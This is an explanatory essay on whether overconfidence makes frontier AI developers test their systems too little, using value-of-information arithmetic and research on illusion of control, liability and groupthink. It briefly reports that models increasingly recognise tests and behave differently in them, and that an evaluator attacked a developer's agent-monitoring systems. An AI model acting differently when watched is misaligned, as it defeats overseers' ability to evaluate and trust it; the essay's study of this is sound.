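# Does confidence lead AI developers to check their own systems too little?

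## What does it mean for a developer to be too confident to check?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of what such systems can do. "Checking" here means any work the developer pays for, whoever does it, to find out whether a system is unsafe. For example, the work might test whether the system would help someone make a weapon or break into computers, or whether it can get around its own restrictions. Checking can happen before release and for as long as people use the system. It takes money and staff time, and sometimes delays a release.

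Several researchers suspect that developers check their systems too little because they are too sure of themselves. They think a company that feels in control of its system sees little reason to look for problems, so it runs fewer tests and seeks less outside scrutiny than the risk warrants. The claim is as much about organisations as about AI, and much of the relevant evidence comes from psychology, business research and the history of industrial accidents.

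### How developers check their systems

The basic tool for checking an AI system is the evaluation, a planned test of what the system can do or tends to do. It may be a set of exam questions, a software task, or a probe for dangerous knowledge such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards. Test designers cannot foresee every use, and models increasingly recognise a test and behave differently in it.

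Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people who act as adversaries or hostile users. A red team can adapt to the system it is testing, trying a new phrasing when the last one fails. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how developers use both staff and outside specialists for this before release and summarise the findings in a public "system card". A system may still have flaws even if a red team finds none. Bengio and colleagues note that teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws, and that the outcome depends on who is on the team and how many rounds of attack they get. A check's detection rate is the probability that it finds a serious flaw when one is present.

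An audit is a structured examination of whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard. It can be internal, done by the developer's own staff, or external, done by outsiders. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that "internal audit" also has a narrower meaning in corporate governance, where it refers to a permanent team that reports to the board of directors and is independent of senior management.

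Developers continue to check a system after release. They track how people use it, collect reports of incidents and sometimes pay "bug bounties" to members of the public who find flaws.

The people who built the system do much of this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders have mostly tested models before release through an external interface, which lets them see the model but not the company around it. The first exception came in March 2026, when one employee of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Company policies leave room for discretion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The law has begun to limit this discretion. The paper cites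 an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

A developer may write a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With or without one, the developer usually reaches that conclusion itself, from its own tests and judgement, which is called self-assessed assurance. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and then judges its own safeguards sufficient. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. If the developer's confidence is misplaced, there may be nobody able to correct it in time.

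Two further terms, "safety culture" and "safety climate", come from older hazardous industries. The nuclear industry began using "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The group expected everyone in the industry to respond to its description of good practice with "But this is what we do already". Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) define the narrower term, "safety climate", as employees' shared perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers study culture through observation and interviews, but they measure climate with questionnaires, so a climate score reflects what staff believe, which may be wrong.

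### Perceived control and three kinds of overconfidence

Perceived control is how far people believe that their own actions determine an outcome, whether or not that is true. In *Perceived Control*, a guide for health researchers, Thompson and Schlehofer describe it as the sense of having the ability, resources or opportunities to bring about good outcomes and avoid bad ones. For an AI developer, the outcome is how its system behaves, and the sense of control comes from things like filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw a model.

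People's beliefs about how much control they have are only loosely related to how much they actually have. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, an experiment with unpleasant stimuli, people who could influence the stimuli mostly perceived that they could, but 47.5% of those who had no influence also perceived some.

A strong sense of control is overconfidence only when it exceeds the control a person actually has. Moore and Healy showed in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that psychologists had been using the word for three different things. The table gives Moore and Healy's definitions and examples, along with an invented AI developer example for each.

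| Form | In a classroom or laboratory | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation: rating one's performance, control or chance of success too high | A student thinks he got five of ten quiz questions right. He got three. | A company believes its filters stop 99 in 100 requests for help with a weapon. They stop 90. |
| Overplacement: rating oneself too high relative to others | A student thinks her score was the best in the class. Half the class beat her. | A company regards itself as the most careful in the industry. An independent comparison puts it in the middle. |
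| Overprecision: being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate | People give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer. Fewer than half do. | A company measures a model's success rate on a hacking task at 2% and rules out anything above 3%. A better test would have drawn out 20%. |

The hacking example has a counterpart in the technical literature. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a checklist of ways a safety case can fail, including overconfidence. As a remedy, it suggests that developers compare their evaluation methods with independent baselines, since similar methods may have missed a capability elsewhere.

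Moore and Healy classify the "illusion of control" as a form of overestimation. They add that people mostly overestimate their control when they have little of it and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot, a qualification that popular accounts tend to omit.

Overestimation and overplacement also tend to turn up on opposite kinds of task. Moore and Healy explain this with a simple model. A student who has finished a quiz but not seen her mark has two things to go on: the score she expected beforehand, *m*, and her rough impression of how it went, *y*. Her best estimate of her own score is a weighted average of the two:

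estimate = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1 and grows as her impression gets less reliable. She gives *m* even more weight when estimating other people's scores, because she knows less about them.

Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, but the quiz was hard and everyone, including her, scored 2. Suppose her impression is accurate, and *w* is one third for her own score and two thirds for everyone else's. She then estimates her own score at 3 and the others' at 4, so she overestimates her score but still thinks she did worse than the others. On an easy quiz where everyone scored 8, she would estimate her own score at 7 and the others' at 6, so she would underestimate her score but think she did better than the others.

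Moore and Healy tested the model on quiz-takers, so it may well not apply to companies. If it does, a developer's boast that it is safer than its rivals is only weak evidence that it overrates its control. If keeping an advanced system safe proves harder than the industry expected, the model predicts that developers will overrate their own control and, if anything, suspect that others are doing better.

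Overconfidence in this model does not require vanity either. The student reasons correctly from poor information and still ends up too optimistic after a hard quiz. A developer in her position would stay too optimistic until it had better information, which checking provides. Too little checking can therefore cause overconfidence as well as result from it, so a correlation between the two is hard to interpret on its own.

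### The claim in three links

Spelled out, the claim about developers is a chain:

1. The developer believes that it has more control over its system than it has.
2. Because of that belief, further checking looks less valuable to it.
3. It therefore spends less on checking than it otherwise would.

Each link could fail while the others hold, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Showing that a developer overrates its control requires a record of what it believed beforehand and an independent measure of the truth. An accident is not enough, because a company that saw a 10% chance of a failure and then suffered one may have been perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. A long run of predictions would be stronger evidence, as would an outside test of safeguards that the company had already declared adequate.

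Comparing confident companies with worried ones will not show whether the belief makes checking seem less valuable, because a company with excellent safeguards has good reason both to feel confident and to test less. The clearest evidence would come from changing people's sense of control while keeping the real risk fixed, which experimenters can do in a laboratory but would struggle to do in a company.

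Establishing the last link requires figures on how much money, staff time and delay developers accept for testing, and some reason to think that confidence kept those amounts low. A developer may believe that another month of testing would be worthwhile and skip it anyway because a rival is about to release. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, quotes a remark about aiming not to be the least compliant company in AI safety but "to be the second least". That aim is a response to competition and shows no overconfidence about safety.

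Spending figures could also miss part of the effect. The same study found that familiarity with a company's safeguards can narrow what its own red-teamers think of trying, and that working closely with the model's developers can bias them. Such a team might find less on the same budget, in which case confidence would have lowered the detection rate without reducing spending.

### Too little by whose standard?

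"Too little" can mean two things, and arguments about AI companies often confuse them. Suppose a round of red-teaming costs $2 million and, on an accurate estimate, would reduce a company's expected losses by $3 million. The company is sure of its safeguards, so it expects to save only $1 million and skips the round. It has invested too little by its own standards, because it would have paid for the round if it had had better information.

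A company can also check less than is good for society without being overconfident. If the exercise really would save the company only $1 million but would spare other people $10 million of harm, a company with perfectly accurate beliefs that considers only its own losses would still skip it. Bengio and colleagues describe this second problem as a market failure, because many harms from AI fall on third parties and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They add that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

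A real company may well both underestimate its risks and give too little weight to losses that fall on outsiders. Better information about risk corrects only the first problem, which makes the company check less than its own goals warrant. Correcting the second takes liability, regulation or some other way of making outsiders' losses count in the company's decisions. Evidence that developers check less than the public would want therefore doesn't by itself show that they are overconfident.

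### Who has made the claim

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, drafted an early version of this argument in 2018, in a passage cut from a longer paper because a prospective co-author objected. Critch published it years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Critch argues that without a mature science for judging whether a powerful system is controllable, developers will fall back on intuition, which has well-documented faults. One is the illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer defined in 1975 as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the objective odds warrant. Critch also lists optimism about one's own exposure to harm, persistence with a failing course of action, a growing fondness for familiar things, and insensitivity to the scale of a catastrophe. Critch tried to choose effects that had replicated well,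 but the studies concern people in other situations (software teams are the closest case), and Critch offers no measurements of AI developers. The list also bears mainly on the first link, because it gives reasons a developer might misjudge its system but doesn't address how much checking the developer would then do.

Leading developers have committed to pausing work on a model if their safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. Schuett argues that because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Evaluators who also build the model may play down worrying results, "consciously or not". Only staff who talk themselves into believing the safeguards work are overconfident, not those who know better and sign off anyway. Even in the first group, the overconfidence stems from commercial pressure, which may restore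 the belief after someone corrects it.

The most recent of the three accounts, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), focuses on experience. Its title refers to the way organisations come to treat warning signs as normal, and it uses NASA and Boeing as precedents. It argues that each generation of AI systems released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even as capabilities grow. It comes closest of the three to describing the whole chain, from past success to resistance to stricter checks. But it also describes evaluations and red-teaming as potential obstacles to a company's competitive position, and a company could cut them for that reason without believing its system is safe.

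## Why would confidence make checking look less worthwhile?

A company may test less because it trusts its system or because it wants to keep up with a rival, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. Simple arithmetic helps separate the two reasons by showing where a belief about safety affects the decision and what else could lead to the same choice.

The arithmetic is based on a standard idea in decision theory, the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual measure for cases where only money matters, which is the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain fact before choosing. By that measure, a test is worth nothing to a company that would release its model whatever the result.

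### What a check is worth

Suppose a company is about to release a model and is considering one more check. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a serious flaw, *d* the probability that the check would find the flaw if it exists, *L* the loss if the company releases the model with the flaw, *R* the cost of fixing the flaw before release, and *c* the cost of the check, including any delay.

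If the company releases the model unchecked, its expected loss is *pL*. If it runs the check, it pays *c* for certain. It also pays *R* if the check finds a flaw, which has probability *pd*, and *L* if the check misses one, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). The check is worth the difference:

*pL* − [*c* + *pdR* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*] = *pd*(*L* − *R*) − *c*

This assumes that the check raises no false alarms, that the company fixes every problem the check finds, and that the company would otherwise go ahead with the release.

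In a hypothetical case, a serious flaw costs a company $100 million if it ships and $10 million if it is fixed first. A check costs $2 million and catches 60% of serious flaws. If *p* is the probability of a serious flaw, the check is worth $(54*p* − 2) million, so it pays when *p* exceeds about 3.7%. If the true probability is 10%, the check is worth $3.4 million. A company that estimates 2% expects to lose $0.9 million on the check and skips it.

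Milder overconfidence might do no damage at this stage. A company that puts the risk at 5%, half the true figure, still expects to gain $0.7 million from the check and runs it. Its mistake matters when it decides whether to pay for another round. Suppose that each new round costs the same and catches 60% of the flaws that earlier rounds missed. This is optimistic, since similar teams tend to miss similar things. After one clean round, a company with accurate beliefs lowers its estimate from 10% to 4.3%, which just justifies a second round. After a second clean round, its estimate is 1.7% and it stops, whereas the company that started at 5% stops after one round.

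| Company's initial estimate of the risk | Value it sees in a first round ($ million) | Rounds it runs if all come back clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (accurate) | +3.4 | 2 |
| 5% | +0.7 | 1 |
| 2% | −0.9 | 0 |

Confidence can also lower a company's estimate of *L*. A company may accept that the risk of a flaw is 10% but trust itself to notice trouble after release and withdraw the model before most of the harm occurs. If it thinks this would cut the loss from $100 million to $30 million, it values the check at minus $0.8 million and skips it. That may be a good decision, depending on whether the company really could withdraw the model in time.

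Great worry can also reduce checking. If a company is so worried that it would hold the model back even after a test found no problems, it has no use for the test. Checking is most valuable to a company that is unsure and willing to act on what it finds.

### Trust in tests the company has already passed

By the time a developer considers an outside check, it has usually tested the model itself. The relevant *p* is then the risk that remains after the model has passed. If sound models always pass and flawed ones slip through with probability 1 − *d*, Bayes' rule gives

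remaining risk = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose again that a model has a 10% risk of a serious flaw, and the company estimates this correctly. If its internal test catches half of serious flaws, a model that passes still has a 5.3% risk. If the company believes the test catches 95%, it will think the remaining risk is only 0.6%. An outside check with the same cost and detection rate as before has a net value of $0.8 million at the higher risk, but at the lower one it appears to lose $1.7 million. The company undervalues the outside check only because it overrates its own test.

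The same belief makes the company more eager to do its own testing. If the internal test also costs $2 million, it is really worth $2.5 million, but the company values it at almost $6.6 million. The company might therefore spend freely on internal testing while turning outsiders away, and its total testing budget would not reveal a problem.

A test can deserve trust for detecting frequent failures but very little for detecting rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often an unsafe model would pass a test by luck. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 adversarial prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 100 such prompts has only a 0.5% chance of answering all 520 safely. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 59.4%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 94.9%. These figures treat the prompts as independent, but test designers often write many variants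 of a few templates, which makes the true chances of passing higher.

A company that has seen such a test catch common failures could easily trust it too much to catch rare ones. The company could measure how often the test detects a flaw by running it on a model known to have that flaw. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate.

Prior confidence also changes how much evidence a company thinks it needs. Kaur's decision rule depends on how bad a missed danger would be and how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the company is testing whether a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. Someone who applies the rule correctly needs 915 prompts without a harmful response before release if they start at even odds, but only two if they start out 99%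 sure of the lower rate.

Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, also have gaps that make a system look safer than it is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model an evaluator who rates a system by the most dangerous thing it did in any test. That rating is a lower bound on what the system can do. In the model, the chance of missing a system that has crossed a danger threshold falls exponentially as evaluators add sensitive tests above the threshold. A company that believes its detection rate is 95% when it is actually 50% therefore believes its tests are more than four times as sensitive as they are.

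### When confidence leads to more effort

A sense of control can also give people a reason to act, so a confident developer might check more.

Spinnewijn (2012), in *Insurance and Perceptions*, distinguishes two kinds of optimism, using π(*e*) for the true chance of a good outcome when a person makes effort *e* and π̂(*e*) for the chance the person perceives. A baseline-optimistic person overrates the chance of success at every level of effort (π̂(*e*) ≥ π(*e*)). A control-optimistic person overrates how much a little more effort would help (π̂′(*e*) ≥ π′(*e*)).

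People in the model increase their effort until they think a little more would not be worth it. Their effort therefore depends on how much difference they think it makes, and the more control-optimistic of two people always tries harder.

Spinnewijn gives the example of a driver who underestimates the chance of a crash when driving carelessly. This driver is baseline-optimistic but control-pessimistic, because someone who sees little danger in careless driving will also see little benefit in driving carefully. An entrepreneur who overrates their own ability may instead be optimistic in both ways. If ability makes each hour of work more productive, the entrepreneur will overestimate the gain from working harder, and so will work harder.

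A check lowers the chance that a flaw ships by *p* × *d*, where *p* is the chance that the flaw exists and *d* is the chance that the check catches it. A company that underestimates *p*, perhaps because its engineers think their filters have already solved the problem, will check too little. A company that overestimates *d* for a check it has yet to run, perhaps because its engineers think red-teaming finds nearly everything, will be too eager to run it. Confidence should therefore lead AI developers to check too little only if they are confident in work they have already done, or in their ability to contain trouble later.

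Underestimating how well a check works can discourage checking, just as overconfidence in the system can. If the company in the example thought the check would catch only one flaw in five, it would expect to lose $0.2 million by running it, even if it had estimated the risk accurately.

There is little evidence on which kind of optimism people tend to have. *Unemployed but Optimistic* (Spinnewijn, 2014) analysed a survey of 1,487 job seekers in Michigan and Maryland. On average they expected to find work in 6.8 weeks but took at least 23, so they were strongly baseline-optimistic. But they may have underrated their control. Those who searched twice as often were unemployed for 3.4 fewer weeks, but had expected a difference of only 2.0 weeks. People who search more may differ from others in ways that explain this gap, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Spinnewijn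 calls the evidence on control beliefs "lagging".

### Companies that skip the check with accurate beliefs

Now suppose the company knows the risk is 10% and the detection rate is 60%, but would bear only 20 of the 100 in losses, with customers and bystanders bearing the rest. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × (20 − 10) − 2, or minus $1.4 million, to the company, so it skips the check. Counting everyone's losses, the check is still worth $3.4 million. If the company bore less than 10, it would not want to fix a flaw even if someone pointed it out for free.

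One reason a company may bear so little of the loss is that it cannot pay more. A company with $20 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however much damage it does. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (2008) covers in *Liability for Accidents*.

If a company already knows the risk, better information would not lead it to check its system, but liability could. In the example, raising its bill for an accident from 20 to just over 43 would be enough. Liability can also work on an overconfident company, but only if the penalty is larger than the damage. The company that puts the risk at 2% would have to face a bill of about 177.

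Overconfidence and bearing only part of the loss may be impossible to separate in practice, because their effects multiply. The table shows how valuable the check would look to a company, depending on whether its beliefs were accurate or overconfident and whether it bore all or half of the loss.

| Company's estimate of the risk | Bears all 100 | Bears 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (accurate) | +3.4: checks | +0.4: checks |
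| 5% | +0.7: checks | −0.8: skips |

Overconfidence and the smaller share of the loss together stop the check here. Removing either one would restore it, so neither can be singled out as the real cause.

Competition affects the decision mainly by raising the cost of checking, *c*. If a delay for testing would lose the company $4 million in business, the check costs $6 million instead of $2 million, and even a company that bears the full loss and knows the true risk would skip it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites theory and studies of other industries in which highly competitive firms underinvest in safety when they have high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects. It notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It also points out that being careful may protect a company's reputation, which would make the loss, *L*, larger.

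Competition can even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The product firms bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. No company in the model is overconfident. The model has limited relevance to frontier developers because it covers everyday errors such as toxic output, excludes catastrophic risks, and treats safety investment mainly as collecting data for safety training.

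A well-informed company may also avoid a check because knowing about a flaw would be costly. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared firms that must disclose what they learn about their products' risks with firms that need not. Disclosure of what a firm already knows benefits consumers, but firms learn more when they can keep bad results to themselves. Suppose the company in the example must announce every serious flaw it finds, even after fixing it, and expects each announcement to cost $60 million in lawsuits and lost sales. The check is then worth minus $0.2 million to the company.

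In Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 working paper, the effect persists when firms are liable only for negligence but disappears under strict liability. A strictly liable firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, so it no longer minds revealing what it knows.

AI developers may well face a version of this problem. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Some of the other nine may have evaluated risks without publishing the results at release. The index suggests that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested "safe harbours", legal protections for companies that report risks, to help reveal problems early.

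### Not wanting to know

People also avoid bad news because it is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how this can spread through an organisation. In the model, colleagues work on a joint project and all see the same news about its prospects. They feel hope or dread when they think about the future. When the news is bad, each can either accept it and stop, or explain it away, stay hopeful a while longer and carry on.

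Whether a person denies bad news depends on whether others do. If colleagues who ignore the news make the eventual outcome worse, the truth becomes more painful to face, so denial becomes more tempting and spreads. If their optimism improves the outcome, as it might in a sports team, the truth is easier to face and others have less reason to deny it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

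Let *q* be the prior probability of good news, *G* and *B* the project's value after good and bad news, and *k* the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. The same group can settle into either realism or denial when

(1 − *q*)(*G* − *B*) < *k* × (−*B*)

The left side is the ordinary appeal of believing that all is well, and the right side is the damage done by colleagues' denial. Suppose the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and good news has a probability of 80%. The left side is then 4 and the right side is 10*k*, so both outcomes become possible once *k*, the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues, exceeds 40%. People must also be moderately sensitive to hope and dread, because those who hardly care about such feelings face the facts whatever their colleagues do, and those who care a great deal deny them whatever their colleagues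 do.

Workers tend to take on their managers' attitude to bad news more than managers take on theirs, because workers may lose their jobs if managers misjudge the project, while managers lose little if workers are too enthusiastic. Bénabou argues that organisations should protect dissenters in advance, because once bad news arrives everyone may prefer to silence them.

In another version of the model, people choose whether to learn the news, and learning is free. In the checking formula, this would make *c* zero, so any company with something to lose from a flaw would check. Some people in Bénabou's model still decline because they would rather find out later. They are more willing to learn if the news would save them from a serious mistake of their own, and usually less willing if their colleagues' mistakes would hurt them whether or not they knew.

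Higher stakes can therefore have opposite effects in the two models. In the formula, a larger *L* always makes a check more valuable. In Bénabou's model, worse news may end a group's denial, but it can also lead a realistic group into denial if its members depend heavily on one another.

Whether this applies to AI developers depends on the model's assumptions, one of which is that people bend their beliefs to feel better. Bénabou cites experiments in which people who learned how they ranked on an IQ test adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. Both effects vanished when the ranks were random, so the news probably has to matter to people's view of themselves. News about their models may matter to developers in this way, but the experiments did not study developers.

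Denial also spreads among colleagues only if one person's denial harms the others. If most of the harm from a flaw falls on outsiders, staff lose less from one another's mistakes, so denial spreads less easily. An explanation based on harm to outsiders is therefore hard to combine with one based on groupthink, at least for ordinary accidents. This would not apply to a catastrophe that also harmed the staff.

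The effect is strongest where people have few ways to escape the harm. AI researchers can change employers, but that would not protect them from a disaster that affected everyone, and Bénabou puts global warming in the same category. People may also fail to use an escape they have. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved that money elsewhere, though they could have done so at almost any time before the company collapsed.

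Finally, everyone in the main model sees the same warning. In a company where only a small team sees the test results, most staff may simply be uninformed.

Bénabou knew of no formal study of such motivated thinking in a whole firm or market, and relied on case studies and official investigations. Some of the best evidence comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of non-housing companies to buy a home at the peak of the bubble. They apparently believed in the market, though an honest mistake would explain this as well as wishful thinking would. Analysts at banks that issued the securities understood fairly well the losses that a fall in house prices would cause (*L* in the checking formula), but thought a fall very unlikely, even after prices had started to drop across the country.

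## Do people who feel in control take fewer precautions?

Laboratory experiments can separate people's sense of control from the real risk, but only a few record what people then do as well as what they believe.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. The experimenters gave patients a dial and told them that it could reduce the gas. The dial had no effect on the gas, but having it significantly reduced their panic symptoms and anxiety. A false sense of control can evidently calm people, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also makes them careless.

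### The illusion of control

The best-known experiments on false feelings of control are in Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975). Langer predicted that people would become overconfident about games of pure chance if the games had features of skilled activities, such as choice, competition, familiarity and involvement. In one study, 27 office workers bought a $1 lottery ticket they had chosen themselves, and 26 bought one the experimenter gave them. Before the draw, those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, and the others wanted $1.96.

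Another of Langer's studies comes closer to measuring precaution. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days, and others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to exchange their tickets for tickets in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Keeping the ticket meant turning down better odds, much as a company might turn down an easy and useful check.

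A sense of control is only one possible explanation. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* that people who chose a ticket may have liked the player on it. They may also have expected to feel worse if they gave up a ticket they had chosen and it won.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce Langer's results. Clark and Wohl report that Robert Ladouceur's team had trouble doing so with coin tosses and dice. According to a passage quoted in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a statistics blog post, Kühberger and colleagues ran four replication experiments in 1995, and all four failed. *Click'n'Roll*, an economics experiment that let some participants control how a gamble was resolved, also found no evidence of the illusion.

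Klusowski and colleagues ran by far the largest test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants, and registered their plans in advance. In the first nine experiments, some people chose their own lottery numbers, colours or chocolates, and others had them assigned at random. Those who chose did not feel more likely to win, bet more money or expect a better chocolate than the others. In the tenth experiment, the researchers checked whether their measure could detect a sense of control at all. When some numbers were more likely to win, people who could choose their numbers bet 25 cents of a 50-cent bonus, compared with 20 cents for people who could not choose. When all the numbers had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

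A small difference did appear when the researchers hid a prize in one of three boxes and asked participants for their exact chance of winning. People who chose a box gave an average of 35.6% and those who didn't gave 32.1%, though 76% of all participants gave the correct answer of about a third. The last two experiments compared estimates made before and after a choice, and indicated that a minority of people had favoured one box from the start and then picked it.

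Clark and Wohl accept this result but suspect that it refutes a straw man. Lottery players often choose family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and choice is only one of many things that can strengthen such a belief. AI developers probably choose a safeguard because they already think it will work, and the result suggests that the choice itself should add little to their confidence in it.

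The evidence that early success creates a sense of control is somewhat better. In a second paper from 1975, Langer and Roth found that an early run of wins at a game of chance could affect how much control people thought they had. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two online repeats from 2022. One succeeded with a smaller effect than expected, and the other had mixed results. A developer whose first few models cause no serious harm may be in a similar position to a player who wins early, although the developer's success is unlikely to be pure luck.

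Developers have some real control over their systems, so lotteries are a poor model for them. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, studied situations in which people do have control. Collins, in an essay also called *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one of their tasks, in which participants judged how much their mouse clicks changed the colour of a screen. Participants overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and judged it accurately when clicking always worked. Gino and colleagues found across three studies that people underestimated high control. They concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly but have no general tendency to exaggerate it.

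The reliability of the data is in question. Many Co-Authors' page *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* lets authors explain where their data came from and whether they plan to retract a paper. Moore writes there that Gino handled all the data files. Moore never had access to the raw data. However, a later preregistered replication of the second study largely reproduced its results.

If developers judge their control in the same way, those with the weakest safeguards will overrate them the most, while a company whose filters stop nearly everything might underrate them and test more than it needs to.

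### Feeling in control and feeling safe

Outside the laboratory, people who feel more in control of a danger also tend to have a stronger "optimistic bias", which is the tendency to think that bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) found this relationship in a meta-analysis of 27 independent samples. The strength of the relationship varied with nationality, whether the participants were students, their risk status and how researchers measured the bias.

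People could show this bias by underrating their own risk or by overrating everyone else's. Helweg-Larsen reports in *Overview of Moderators* that perceived control mainly affects people's estimates of their own risk. A company that thinks this way would underestimate the probability of a serious flaw (*p* in the checking formula) and so would see less value in a check.

The studies in the meta-analysis measured only beliefs, and a correlation between perceived control and optimism is weak evidence that people are mistaken. A careful driver has more control over the chance of a crash than a careless one, and is right to expect fewer crashes. Optimism might also lead to perceived control, if people who expect things to go well infer that they must be in control.

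People can be optimistic about their risk relative to others but pessimistic about it in absolute terms, as in Moore and Healy's model. Helweg-Larsen describes a survey of 813 people with poorly controlled high blood pressure. They thought they were less likely than similar people to have a heart attack, but still estimated their own risk as higher than the researchers calculated. The value of a precaution depends on the absolute risk, so these patients may have been motivated enough to take precautions.

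Correcting a belief may not change behaviour either. Clark and Wohl describe a study by Williams and Connolly, who added material on the mathematics of gambling to an undergraduate statistics course. The students did better on an end-of-term test, but the material did not change how they gambled.

### When confidence reduces effort

Researchers who study motivation have looked more directly at what confident people do, using the term "self-efficacy" for a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. Managers have often heard that they should raise their staff's self-efficacy, because confident people usually work harder and perform better. The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues have argued since 2001 that confidence can also make people put in less effort.

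*Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (Beck and Schmidt, 2015) describes a 2008 experiment by Vancouver. Participants had three minutes to "nail" as many boards as they could by clicking on squares that moved around a computer screen. Before each board, they learned its size and decided how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They were more likely to skip small boards, which they were less confident of hitting. But when they attempted a small board, they allowed more time for it than for a large one.

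Confidence therefore made people more willing to start a task and less willing to spend time on it. The experiment can't show what happens when confidence is misplaced, because larger boards really were easier to hit and needed less time.

In their first study, Beck and Schmidt gave students at an American university 42 high-school mathematics problems in six equally difficult blocks, and 70 students finished. Before each block, the students rated how confident they were of getting various numbers of answers right. Half the students would enter a draw for $50 prizes, which gave them some reason to try. The researchers randomly assigned some students to a limit of seven minutes per block and let the others take as long as they liked.

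The researchers compared each student's more and less confident moments, which avoids confusing confidence with ability. With the time limit, students spent 5.3 fewer seconds on each problem for every one-point rise in confidence, compared with an average of about 41 seconds. With unlimited time, they spent 12.5 more seconds, compared with an average of about 78.

Working faster was often sensible under the time limit. The table gives Beck and Schmidt's estimates for a student working against the clock.

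| Student's confidence | Time per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points below the student's average | 56 seconds | 59% |
| Average | 43 seconds | 64% |
| 2.5 points above the student's average | 29 seconds | 59% |

Unconfident students spent too long on each problem, and very confident students hurried. The extremes in the table are rare, since 2.5 points is about three times the typical variation in a student's confidence. The study did not manipulate confidence, so something else may have changed along with it. Beck and Schmidt manipulated confidence in a second study, and people again used their confidence to divide effort between competing tasks.

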